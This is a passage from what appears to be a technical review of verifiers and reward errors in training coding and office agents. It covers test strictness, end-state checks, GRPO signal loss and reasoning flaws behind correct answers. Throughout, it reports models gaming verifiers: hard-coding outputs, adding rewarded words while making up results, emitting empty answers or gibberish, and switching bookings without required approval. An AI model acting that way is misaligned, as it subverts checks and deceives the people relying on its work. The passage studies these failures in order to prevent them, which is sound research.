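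Neither check prevents tests from rejecting a correct patch that differs from the reference. The test that imports `get_annotation`, for example, passes on the reference patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) addresses this problem by auditing 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set. The audit concludes that a task's tests are too strict only if they reject an actual alternative fix when run. A language model still judges whether that fix is reasonable. Repairs usually add the missing requirement to the task's description and leave the tests unchanged. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 passed a second audit without revealing the solution.

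Despite these faults, running tests can still be much better than asking a model to read the work. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model judge 43,445 coding trajectories, using the test results available for every run as the correct labels. The model recognised 51 of the 14,704 failed runs. Extensive training on similar trajectories raised its overall accuracy from 57% to 78%, but it still missed 36% of the failures. Stronger models may do better.

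### Checking the state an agent leaves behind

For work outside programming, the verifier can inspect the records or files the agent changed. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A verifier that checks the booking fails this run, while one that checks only the reply might pass it.

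ThinkingBox is a test environment for such agents, with 507 benchmark tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. The agent talks to a simulated user, played by a language model, and changes the records through tools. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the verdict as

$$V(x, \rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho),$$

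where $x$ is the task, $\rho$ the trajectory, $s_T$ the final state of the records and $e$ the changes that the agent made. Each check $c_i$ returns 0 or 1, so one failed check makes the product 0. The main check compares the whole database with the expected one. It therefore catches a missing update, a duplicate ticket or a change to the wrong customer's record, none of which an answer checker would see.

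An end-state check ignores the order of the agent's steps and accepts any route to the right result. Microsoft contrasts this with a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed sequence. An agent that opens the support ticket first, skips an unnecessary lookup or retries after a temporary error would fail that test even if it reached the right result.

An end-state check can catch an unauthorised action if the resulting database differs from the expected one. In one task, company policy requires a manager's approval before a traveller can switch rooms, so the expected database still shows the old room, and an agent that makes the switch fails. The check misses violations that leave the database in the expected state. If an agent should ask a customer to confirm a cancellation but cancels without asking, the database looks the same as it would if the customer had agreed. Opening a confidential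 record doesn't change the database either.

Verifiers also miss side effects in anything they don't check. An agent that fixes the refunds script and deletes an unrelated file passes if the verifier checks only the total. Rajan tested for this kind of gap on 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference outputs in known ways and running each task's verifier on them. For 35 tasks, the verifier rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five verifiers accepted a table with all the locations missing because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value.

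Even ThinkingBox's full comparison leaves out what the agent tells the user. In 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent can make the correct change, describe it wrongly and still pass. In the other 30, a language model also answers a narrow question, such as whether the reply explains that a room preference depends on availability. Li, Ko and colleagues left model judges out of the 477 tasks so that the verdict would not vary from one judgement to the next.

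The benchmark also accepts exactly one end state per task, which is why it excludes work with several defensible outcomes. Much office work has more than one defensible outcome, so the method covers less of it than the variety of the 507 tasks might suggest.

### Checking each change

The verifier in Meta's *ARE* (2025) compares individual changes instead of final states. ARE simulates a phone with apps such as email, messaging and a calendar. For each task, an annotator records the smallest set of write actions (actions that change something) that solves it. The verifier ignores reading and searching, because many ways of finding information can lead to the right changes.

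The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool as many times as the annotator did. It then pairs each of the annotator's actions with one of the agent's. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, while a language model compares free text such as the wording of the reply. The agent must also carry out each action after the ones it depends on and, in some tasks, within a time limit.

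Such a verifier can distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time, even though the final calendars are identical. The difference matters when the mistake has consequences before the agent corrects it, such as invitations going out. But a correction takes an extra write action, so the tool counts no longer match and the run fails. This gate would therefore remove useful examples of recovery from errors. It would also fail an agent that sends the right message through a different app from the one the annotator used.

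Meta tested the verifier in two ways. It first altered the recorded solutions so that they should clearly pass or fail, then checked the verifier's verdicts. Because such alterations catch only errors that someone has anticipated, Meta also had people label 450 trajectories from real agents with the correct verdict. For comparison, a language-model judge evaluated the same trajectories using the full list of criteria and the agent's actions. The verifier and the judge both used Llama 3.3 70B.

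| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that roughly 140 of the 450 runs succeeded. As a gate, the language model alone would have admitted about 115 good runs and 100 bad ones. ARE's verifier would have admitted about 133 good runs and one or two bad ones. Breaking the judgement into small comparisons, most of them exact, made the same model far more useful.

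The labels record what the verifier should return under its own rules, so the test cannot show whether those rules are too strict. An agent trained against the verifier learned to exploit it, as happened with Huang and colleagues' judge, and Meta added a check that the agent's messages make sense overall.

### Rewarding the end state

ThinkingBox is good evidence for a strict check on outcomes alone. Li, Ko and colleagues used its pass-or-fail verdict as the only reward in training Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They used GRPO, with groups of eight rollouts, on 187 tasks outside the benchmark that the model had solved some of the time before training. Training raised the model's average success rate on the 507 benchmark tasks, each run 20 times, from 51.70% to 60.78%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points on each figure. That put it above GPT-6 Astra (58.31%) and below Claude Opus 5 (66.50%).

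Success rose in all five domains. The largest gain was in support for a bank's employees, from 47.88% to 62.40%, and the smallest was in retail, from 64.03% to 67.91%. Kundu and Milletari (2026) report in *ThinkingBox* that, on the room-switching task, the model switched the room without the manager's approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20. The developers did not write a separate reward for obeying policy, because in tasks like this one, breaking the policy leaves the database in the wrong state.

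Training mainly made the agent more consistent. The number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) notes that the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. *DeepSeekMath* found much the same in mathematics. For a company that wants to rely on an agent, the added consistency may matter more than a few newly solved tasks.

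The result is limited evidence for strict checks. According to PyTorchKR, the training tasks are not public. The code's documentation says they come from the same kinds of workflow as the benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other work. Li, Ko and colleagues also trained two other models, but with the same kind of reward, so their results show that an agent can learn from a strict database check, but not how much it would have learned from a looser one.

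## What verifier errors do to training

A stricter check passes fewer wrong attempts but fails more correct ones. If these errors are random, a short calculation shows how much of the learning signal remains.

### How errors shrink the signal

Let $c$ be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the reward from the verifier. The verifier passes a wrong attempt with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and fails a correct one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. On average, a wrong attempt earns $a$ and a correct one earns $1-b$. In one line,

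$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = a + (1-a-b)\,c.$$

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, that average is $a + (1-a-b)\,p$ in expectation. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(c-p), \qquad J = 1-a-b.$$

The term $a$ cancels because it adds the same expected amount to every attempt, which doesn't affect comparisons between them. A perfect verifier would give $c-p$, so errors multiply the signal by $J$. Known as Youden's index, $J$ is the share of correct attempts that pass minus the share of wrong attempts that pass.

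If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, then $J = 0.7$. In a group of eight attempts with two correct, a correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.9, a wrong one receives 0.2, and the group average is 0.375. Relative to that average, a correct attempt gets +0.525 and a wrong one gets -0.175. A perfect verifier would give +0.75 and -0.25, so the errors shrink both values to 70% of their correct size.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts differ by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the average reward. In the example, the difference falls from 2.31 to 1.45, or 63% of its original size.

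Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how a whole training run will go. If $J$ is positive, wrong attempts become steadily rarer and verifier errors only slow the improvement. If $J$ is 0, accuracy has no consistent trend, and if $J$ is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors, and accuracy switched from rising to falling at $J = 0$, as predicted. In practice, a slower run can also end with lower accuracy, because developers stop training when the budget runs out. Gupta and Joshi add that with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so a run with verifier errors may not catch up even with more steps.

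Two verifiers with the same $J$ can harm training by different amounts. In the same Python experiments, at $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% with a verifier that mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6% with one that mostly accepted wrong programs, compared with 20.8% without verifier errors. Dividing by $\sigma$ may explain part of this. If a quarter of attempts are correct and $J$ is 0.3, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is 1.14 when all the errors are rejections and 0.72 when they are all false passes.

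A verifier that is tolerable as a reward can be a poor filter, because rejection sampling has no group average to subtract. If a quarter of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts wrong attempts at rate $a = 0.2$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b = 0.1$, then 225 correct attempts and 150 wrong ones pass, so 40% of the fine-tuning data is wrong.

The calculation assumes that verifier errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which adjusts the reward for known error rates, makes this assumption explicitly and estimates a single pair of rates for all the training data. The refunds task shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that a fifth of wrong attempts hard-code the total, and that these always pass while all other wrong attempts fail. The rate $a$ is still 0.2 and $J$ is still 0.7, but hard-coding earns a reward of 1 every time,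 while a proper repair earns 0.9 on average. Training will favour hard-coding over the repair, and $a$ will rise as hard-coding becomes more common.

### Errors the model can and cannot learn to cause

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error affects correct or wrong attempts with a fixed probability, whatever they contain. A systematic error depends on the task or on something in the attempt, such as its format. Gupta and Joshi also ask whether the model can produce the feature that causes a systematic false positive often enough for training to reinforce it. If so, the error is within the model's reach; if not, it behaves much more like a random error.

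### Flipping rewards at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that every wrong answer earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. The model's peak accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. Training failed when the share reached 50%.

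Both results fit the formula, which gives a $J$ of 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. At 40%, 60 of every 100 questions push the model the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, leaving a net push of 20 questions in the right direction.

The small loss at 40% is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks. The model started at about 5% accuracy, and when Lv and colleagues rewarded it for stock phrases of careful reasoning, without checking any answers, its accuracy rose to 70.2% before declining. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on knowing which answers were right, so the experiment shows little about how noise affects learning that does depend on it. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in this experiment with only 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was 0.4.

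Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached with correct rewards, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

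Reversing the verdicts on individual attempts did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual reversals and to 0.891 with group reversals. The individual result comes from only two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all eight attempts in a group fail, reversing the whole group produces eight passes, and every advantage is still 0. Reversing verdicts individually at 10% produces at least one false pass in 57% of such groups, and a lone false pass gets an advantage of +2.65. These undeserved advantages don't push training in a consistent direction, but they add noise.

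Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass them. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from one run, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made. Still, even the results at higher noise rates would not have led anyone to expect a loss of nearly 20 points from a small judge. Plesner and colleagues state that their random flips do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

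### Weak tests on real tasks

A weak test suite has such blind spots because it passes the same wrong program every time. Zhang ran an experiment to measure how this affects training, and preregistered the design, the main comparison and the size of loss that would count as meaningful.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP tasks under two rewards. One reward used each task's few original tests, and the other replaced them with the stronger set of about 105. Training was otherwise identical, using GRPO with groups of eight, 400 training steps, and five runs per reward with matching random seeds. Zhang then evaluated all the models on 292 other programming tasks using the stronger tests.

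The models trained on weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the others, which overstated their ability. On the held-out tasks, they finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. This was not a measurable loss, and even a 0.74-point loss would be below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the threshold for a meaningful one.

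Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, Zhang judged 47.6% truly wrong. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because a few tasks supplied many of the programs. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In an earlier version of the audit, the share judged wrong was 68.8%, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the stronger tests.

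In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect programs.

Little damage followed because the model did not learn to write more programs that passed only the weak tests. These made up about 15% of the rewarded work early in training and about the same share at the end. Untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong output on nine of the 11 tasks where the problem was most persistent. On the task that contributed most, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

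The model could write each of the wrong programs, but a bug that happens to pass three tests on one task is usually useless on the next. So no single habit would have earned false passes across the whole training set.

The mistakes were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and measured how often a program passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On tasks where this happened at least once, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training failed the strong tests, against 2.1% on the other tasks. A developer could use the same check, which takes little compute, to decide which test suites to repair first.

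The experiment is a good test of weak suites on small models and short problems, but it does not support broader claims. Two other models, with 1.3 billion and one billion parameters, also received many rewards for wrong code. When Zhang trained both for 800 steps, the share of false passes did not grow, though the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four points in the smaller model. Training also improved the original model by only about two points on held-out tasks, so there was little gain for false rewards to reduce. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

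Long agent tasks may be different, because a larger model working for hundreds of steps has more chances to find a trick that works on many tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for such tasks but no study of how verifier errors affect training.

### When the model can reach the error

Egashira and colleagues built errors into a verifier to see what happens when one trick fools it on every problem. They trained models on sums of long decimal numbers. A program can check these sums perfectly, so they could track true accuracy while the models trained on the faulty verdicts. The table gives pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

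| Error built into the verifier | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Random: half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% |
| Random: half of correct answers fail | 84.1% |
| Systematic: correct answers in a common format fail | 85.2% |
| Systematic: answers within 10% of the right number pass | 69.2% |
| Systematic: answers containing a word linked to sound reasoning pass | 64.3% |
| Systematic: answers containing a word linked to made-up results pass | 0.6% |

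The random errors and the systematic rejections mainly delayed learning. A model can overcome a systematic rejection by changing its format, so that its correct answers are rewarded again. But when the number of training steps is fixed, the delay still worsens the final result. The second model in the study, OLMo3-7B, reached 93.5% with a perfect verifier but only 80.0% when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

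Systematic false passes were far worse. Once a model learns the rewarded feature, every attempt passes, so all advantages are 0 and learning stops. Final accuracy depends on how the model's work changed before that point. When the first word in the table was rewarded, the model added it and continued to reason properly, so accuracy stalled at 64.3%. With the second word, the model adopted the style of answer in which that word usually appears and made up its results, so accuracy collapsed.

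Egashira and colleagues measure this link between a feature and good work as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain feature $t$ and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that attempt $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. Training tends to collapse if the feature is common at the start and $C(t)$ is negative. If $C(t)$ is positive, accuracy usually stalls, even when the feature starts out rare, because the feature spreads along with correct work. A rare feature with a negative $C(t)$ tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

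Whether training reaches a verifier's error therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues repeated the worst case with a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model never wrote the rewarded word, so the error never occurred and training went as well as with a perfect verifier. The error also did little harm when the faulty rule applied only half the time, because a wrong answer with the word then received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer received 1.

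A verifier's error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how its errors will affect training. When Egashira and colleagues changed the tolerance rule to accept near misses on only one side of the right number, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the results were worse. The one-sided rule seems to have trained the models to give answers that were too high or too low.

Natural verifiers can fail in the same way, which weakens the main objection to this experiment, that its errors are artificial. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge came to reward gibberish. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge that led five of ten training runs on mathematics to collapse, mostly because the model learned that empty answers would pass.

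They also describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that connects the two uses of the correctness gate. Six models first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained a trick that fooled the test program. During reinforcement learning, two began using the trick within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A few false positives in fine-tuning data can thus enable a model to exploit a verifier error during reinforcement learning.

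In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most stalls into delays. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded feature and combined it with correct work.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Both can be right because they studied different errors.

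According to the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), Zhu and Kang argue that earlier researchers underestimated the harm of training models on wrong answer keys. Those researchers saw performance fall by only about 5%, but many of their supposedly wrong keys were correct. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys, training on the wrong ones lowered accuracy by more than 9%.

The wrong keys were especially harmful because they were answers the model itself had given. On a question with such a key, every correct attempt fails, so $b = 1$ and $J = -a$, where $a$ is the share of wrong attempts that match the key. The reward therefore pushes the model towards a mistake it already makes. If the key were a wrong answer that the model never gives, $a$ and $J$ would both be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Correct verdicts elsewhere outweigh random flips as long as the flip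 rate stays below one half.

The results also differ less than the two slogans suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that scores in Zhu and Kang's experiments fell by an average of 9.8 points across five mathematics benchmarks when every answer key was wrong, but by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong. The smaller drop is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results at similar error rates.

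Even purely random errors can do serious harm under some training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the *Noise-corrected GRPO* experiments, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they left out GRPO's clipping rule. Restoring the rule in a short test recovered about six points.

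The remedy also depends on the error. If the error is random and the developer knows both error rates, correcting the reward can restore some of the lost signal. Zhu and Kang tried one such correction on their wrong answer keys, using the true error rates, but it failed, and only rechecking the keys worked.

### When random rewards seem to work

Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. The gain from random rewards is unexpected, because a model should learn nothing from a reward that ignores the answer and so has a $J$ of 0. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

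Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can improve a model because GRPO's clipping rule strengthens habits the model already has. If the rule stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20%, it never limits increases for a token at 0.9, which cannot rise that far, but it stops decreases at 0.72. Random rewards push both ways equally often, so likely tokens tend to gain probability. In this model, the strengthened habit was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on mathematics.

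A rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On problems that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorized answers.

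Other researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains outside the Qwen family. Llama improved with uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic task, although it almost never reasoned in code, so code-style reasoning cannot explain every case. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping.

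Wrong answer keys produce a similar divide. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answer keys with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every key was wrong, but Llama models learned to match the wrong keys and did worse on new problems.

This debate weakens much of the evidence that noise is harmless. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. Lv and colleagues' result comes from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500, so memorised solutions or behaviour the model already had could explain part of it. Two of the other experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. Egashira and colleagues generated new sums for every run, and Zhang compared two rewards on the same model, so any memorised solutions would have helped under both rewards.

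### Learning only from failures

If a failure proves that an attempt is wrong but a pass proves little, one option is to train the model only on the failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called NOPO.

They first measured how one-sided the errors of some common checks are. On two sets of competition programming problems, CodeContests and TACO, they checked a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs with only the few tests that contestants can see. Every program that failed was wrong, since those tests are part of the full test suite. Among the programs that passed, 20.7% were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5% on TACO.

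The false-positive rates behind these figures are only 8.7% and 12.1%, so $J$ is about 0.9 on both sets. More of TACO's passing programs are wrong mainly because its problems are harder and correct programs are rare. By the earlier formula, both checks should work fairly well as rewards, as long as the model does not learn to exploit them.

NOPO gives passing attempts no direct reward. For each failed attempt $y$, training reduces the quantity

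$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ is now the number of passes in a group of $G$ attempts, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the attempt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Reducing it makes the failed attempt less likely. The push fades once the attempt has become much less likely than it was under the reference model.

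The factor $c/G$ weights each failure by the fraction of attempts in the group that passed. In the group of eight with two passes, each failure gets a quarter of the full weight. This weighting is useful because probabilities add up to 1, so making failures less likely makes other outputs more likely, and a failure doesn't show which ones those should be. If some attempts passed, at least part of the probability can move towards them. If none passed, the factor is 0 and the group has no effect on training.

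Xu, He and colleagues trained models with NOPO and with GRPO on the same weak checks and scored them on true correctness. The table shows how often the four-billion-parameter model solved a problem at least once in 1, 16 or 512 attempts.

| Problems | Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| CodeContests | GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
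| CodeContests | NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | NOPO | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

GRPO was clearly better for a single attempt. On CodeContests it gained 12 points even though a fifth of the solutions the check passed were wrong, which is good evidence for plain correctness rewards. With many attempts, NOPO did better, and GRPO fell below the untrained model. It seems that rewarding passes concentrates the model on solutions it already finds, while penalising failures preserves more variety. NOPO's advantage with many attempts carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests, the model's average success rate in 16 attempts on three other programming sets was 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO.

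On these figures, GRPO would be the better choice for an agent that gets only one attempt at a job. NOPO's advantage is useful only if someone can pick the correct attempt out of many. The 512-attempt score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is truly correct, but a developer with only the weak tests may be unable to tell which attempt that is.

NOPO also needs a check that catches most failures and rarely rejects correct work. On a set of olympiad problems, the model checked its own answers and caught only 12.5% of the wrong ones. NOPO beat GRPO there by less than one point over 16 attempts, and with an eight-billion-parameter model GRPO was slightly ahead. Tests that require an unstated function name, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, would make NOPO suppress correct work. NOPO also does not remove a shortcut that passes the check. In the refunds task, the hard-coded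 script would earn no direct reward, but it could still become more common as failed attempts became rarer.

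## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

A verifier that never misjudges an answer can still admit wrong reasoning, because it looks only at the answer. Suppose a shop refunds 20 orders of $15 each but keeps a $2 fee on every order. It pays out 20 × 13 = $260. A model might write:

> 20 × 15 = 320. The fees come to 20 × 2 = 60. 320 − 60 = 260.

If a solution subtracts one product from another and both products are too high by 20, the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. The solution passes the correctness filter, and a student model trained on it learns to copy two false products.

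A model can also guess. Suppose a question asks for the remainder when 7<sup>100</sup> is divided by 5 and offers 1, 2, 3 and 4 as options. A model might write:

> Every power of 7 is odd, so the remainder is odd. That leaves 1 and 3, and 1 is more common.

The answer of 1 is correct, but an odd number can leave an even remainder (7 itself leaves 2), and the last step is a guess.

Of 1,000 blind guesses on four-option questions, about 250 pass, usually between 223 and 277. If the model solves 200 questions and guesses on the other 800, about 400 attempts pass, and half of those are guesses. In rejection sampling, drawing more attempts per question makes this worse. With eight blind guesses per question, at least one passes on about 90% of questions, so the training set fills up with solutions to questions the model cannot answer.

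### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of training on answers with training on reasoning. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, while the other learned from its own solutions whose answers matched the answer key, as in *STaR*. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

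The version that imitated people got 22.3% of answers wrong, similar to the 23.5% for the version trained on answers. Raters then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version for major mistakes. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions from the version that imitated people and 19.8% of those from the version trained on answers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 4.8% and 7.9% if both raters must object, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one objection is enough.

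Some of these mistakes are also fairly minor. One passing solution correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day". That statement is nonsense, but the solution still correctly multiplies by two to get the total for two days.

Answer labels contain more information about a solution's steps than a pass-or-fail filter uses. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the answer labels it was trained on (77%). When the researchers also used the reward model to select solutions for training, the share of correct-answer solutions containing a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

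Uesato and colleagues point out that mathematics may be a favourable case, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant rated on user satisfaction might learn to manipulate its users.

### Checking every step with a program

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on raters by using iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that records which quantities each step needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs. iGSM replaces each result with its remainder after division by 23,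 so 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14.

A solution is valid if a program confirms that it defines every name before using it, uses exactly the right quantities in each step, gets the arithmetic right, and computes what the question asks for in the last step. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters each) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each level. The table shows the results for a model trained only on valid solutions.

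| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, nearly half of the 750 invalid solutions had visible defects, mostly text that the program could not parse. The other 384 looked sound, and their errors were detectable only by comparing them with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. The final answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity happened to have the right value (234 cases) or because a later step multiplied the error by zero (119 cases).

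In a few cases, the error reached the final steps and cancelled out. In one problem, one quantity is 5 more than another, and the answer is 9 times the difference. The model got the first quantity wrong, but the difference was still 5.

Invalid reasoning reaches the right answer by luck unusually often in iGSM, where a quantity has only 23 possible values and about 15% of answers are 0. The figure of 31.6% therefore does not apply to ordinary mathematics. The rise in lucky correct answers with difficulty is more informative. According to the published counts, it happened because the share of solutions that were invalid rose from 20% at 20 operations to 58% at 23. An invalid solution reached the right answer 32% of the time at both levels. The same rise should occur wherever a model attempts problems beyond its ability.

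The gate still helped on the hardest problems. Valid solutions made up 42% of all attempts there and 68% of those with correct answers.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions, always paired with the correct answer. In some training sets, they scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each solution. In another, they gave each problem a solution to a different problem. The table shows the share of correct answers.

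| Solutions in the training set | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
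| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on the lightly scrambled set did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting model's solutions passed the checker. Even with 30% of sentences scrambled, the model did far better on 15-operation problems than one that wrote no solution. The scrambled words still include every name and value, so the model may be able to use them even though a person can't read them. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes reasoning text as a place where a model stores intermediate results, whatever the words mean in English.

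The model trained on unrelated solutions answered 81.7% of the familiar problems correctly, but the model trained on answers alone reached 87.6%, so the unrelated text seems not to have helped. Nearly all the correct answers were on short problems, which these models can solve without writing out any steps. Accuracy was 100% on problems with four operations, 57% with nine and 20% with fifteen.

Earlier researchers had taken concise solutions as a sign that a model plans which steps it needs. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. Only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on concise solutions. Concision may therefore reflect the training text more than planning.

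### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about answer checks. They begin with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has the right answer. This measure counts lucky answers as successes, so they define a stricter one. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts have both a correct answer and correct reasoning, then

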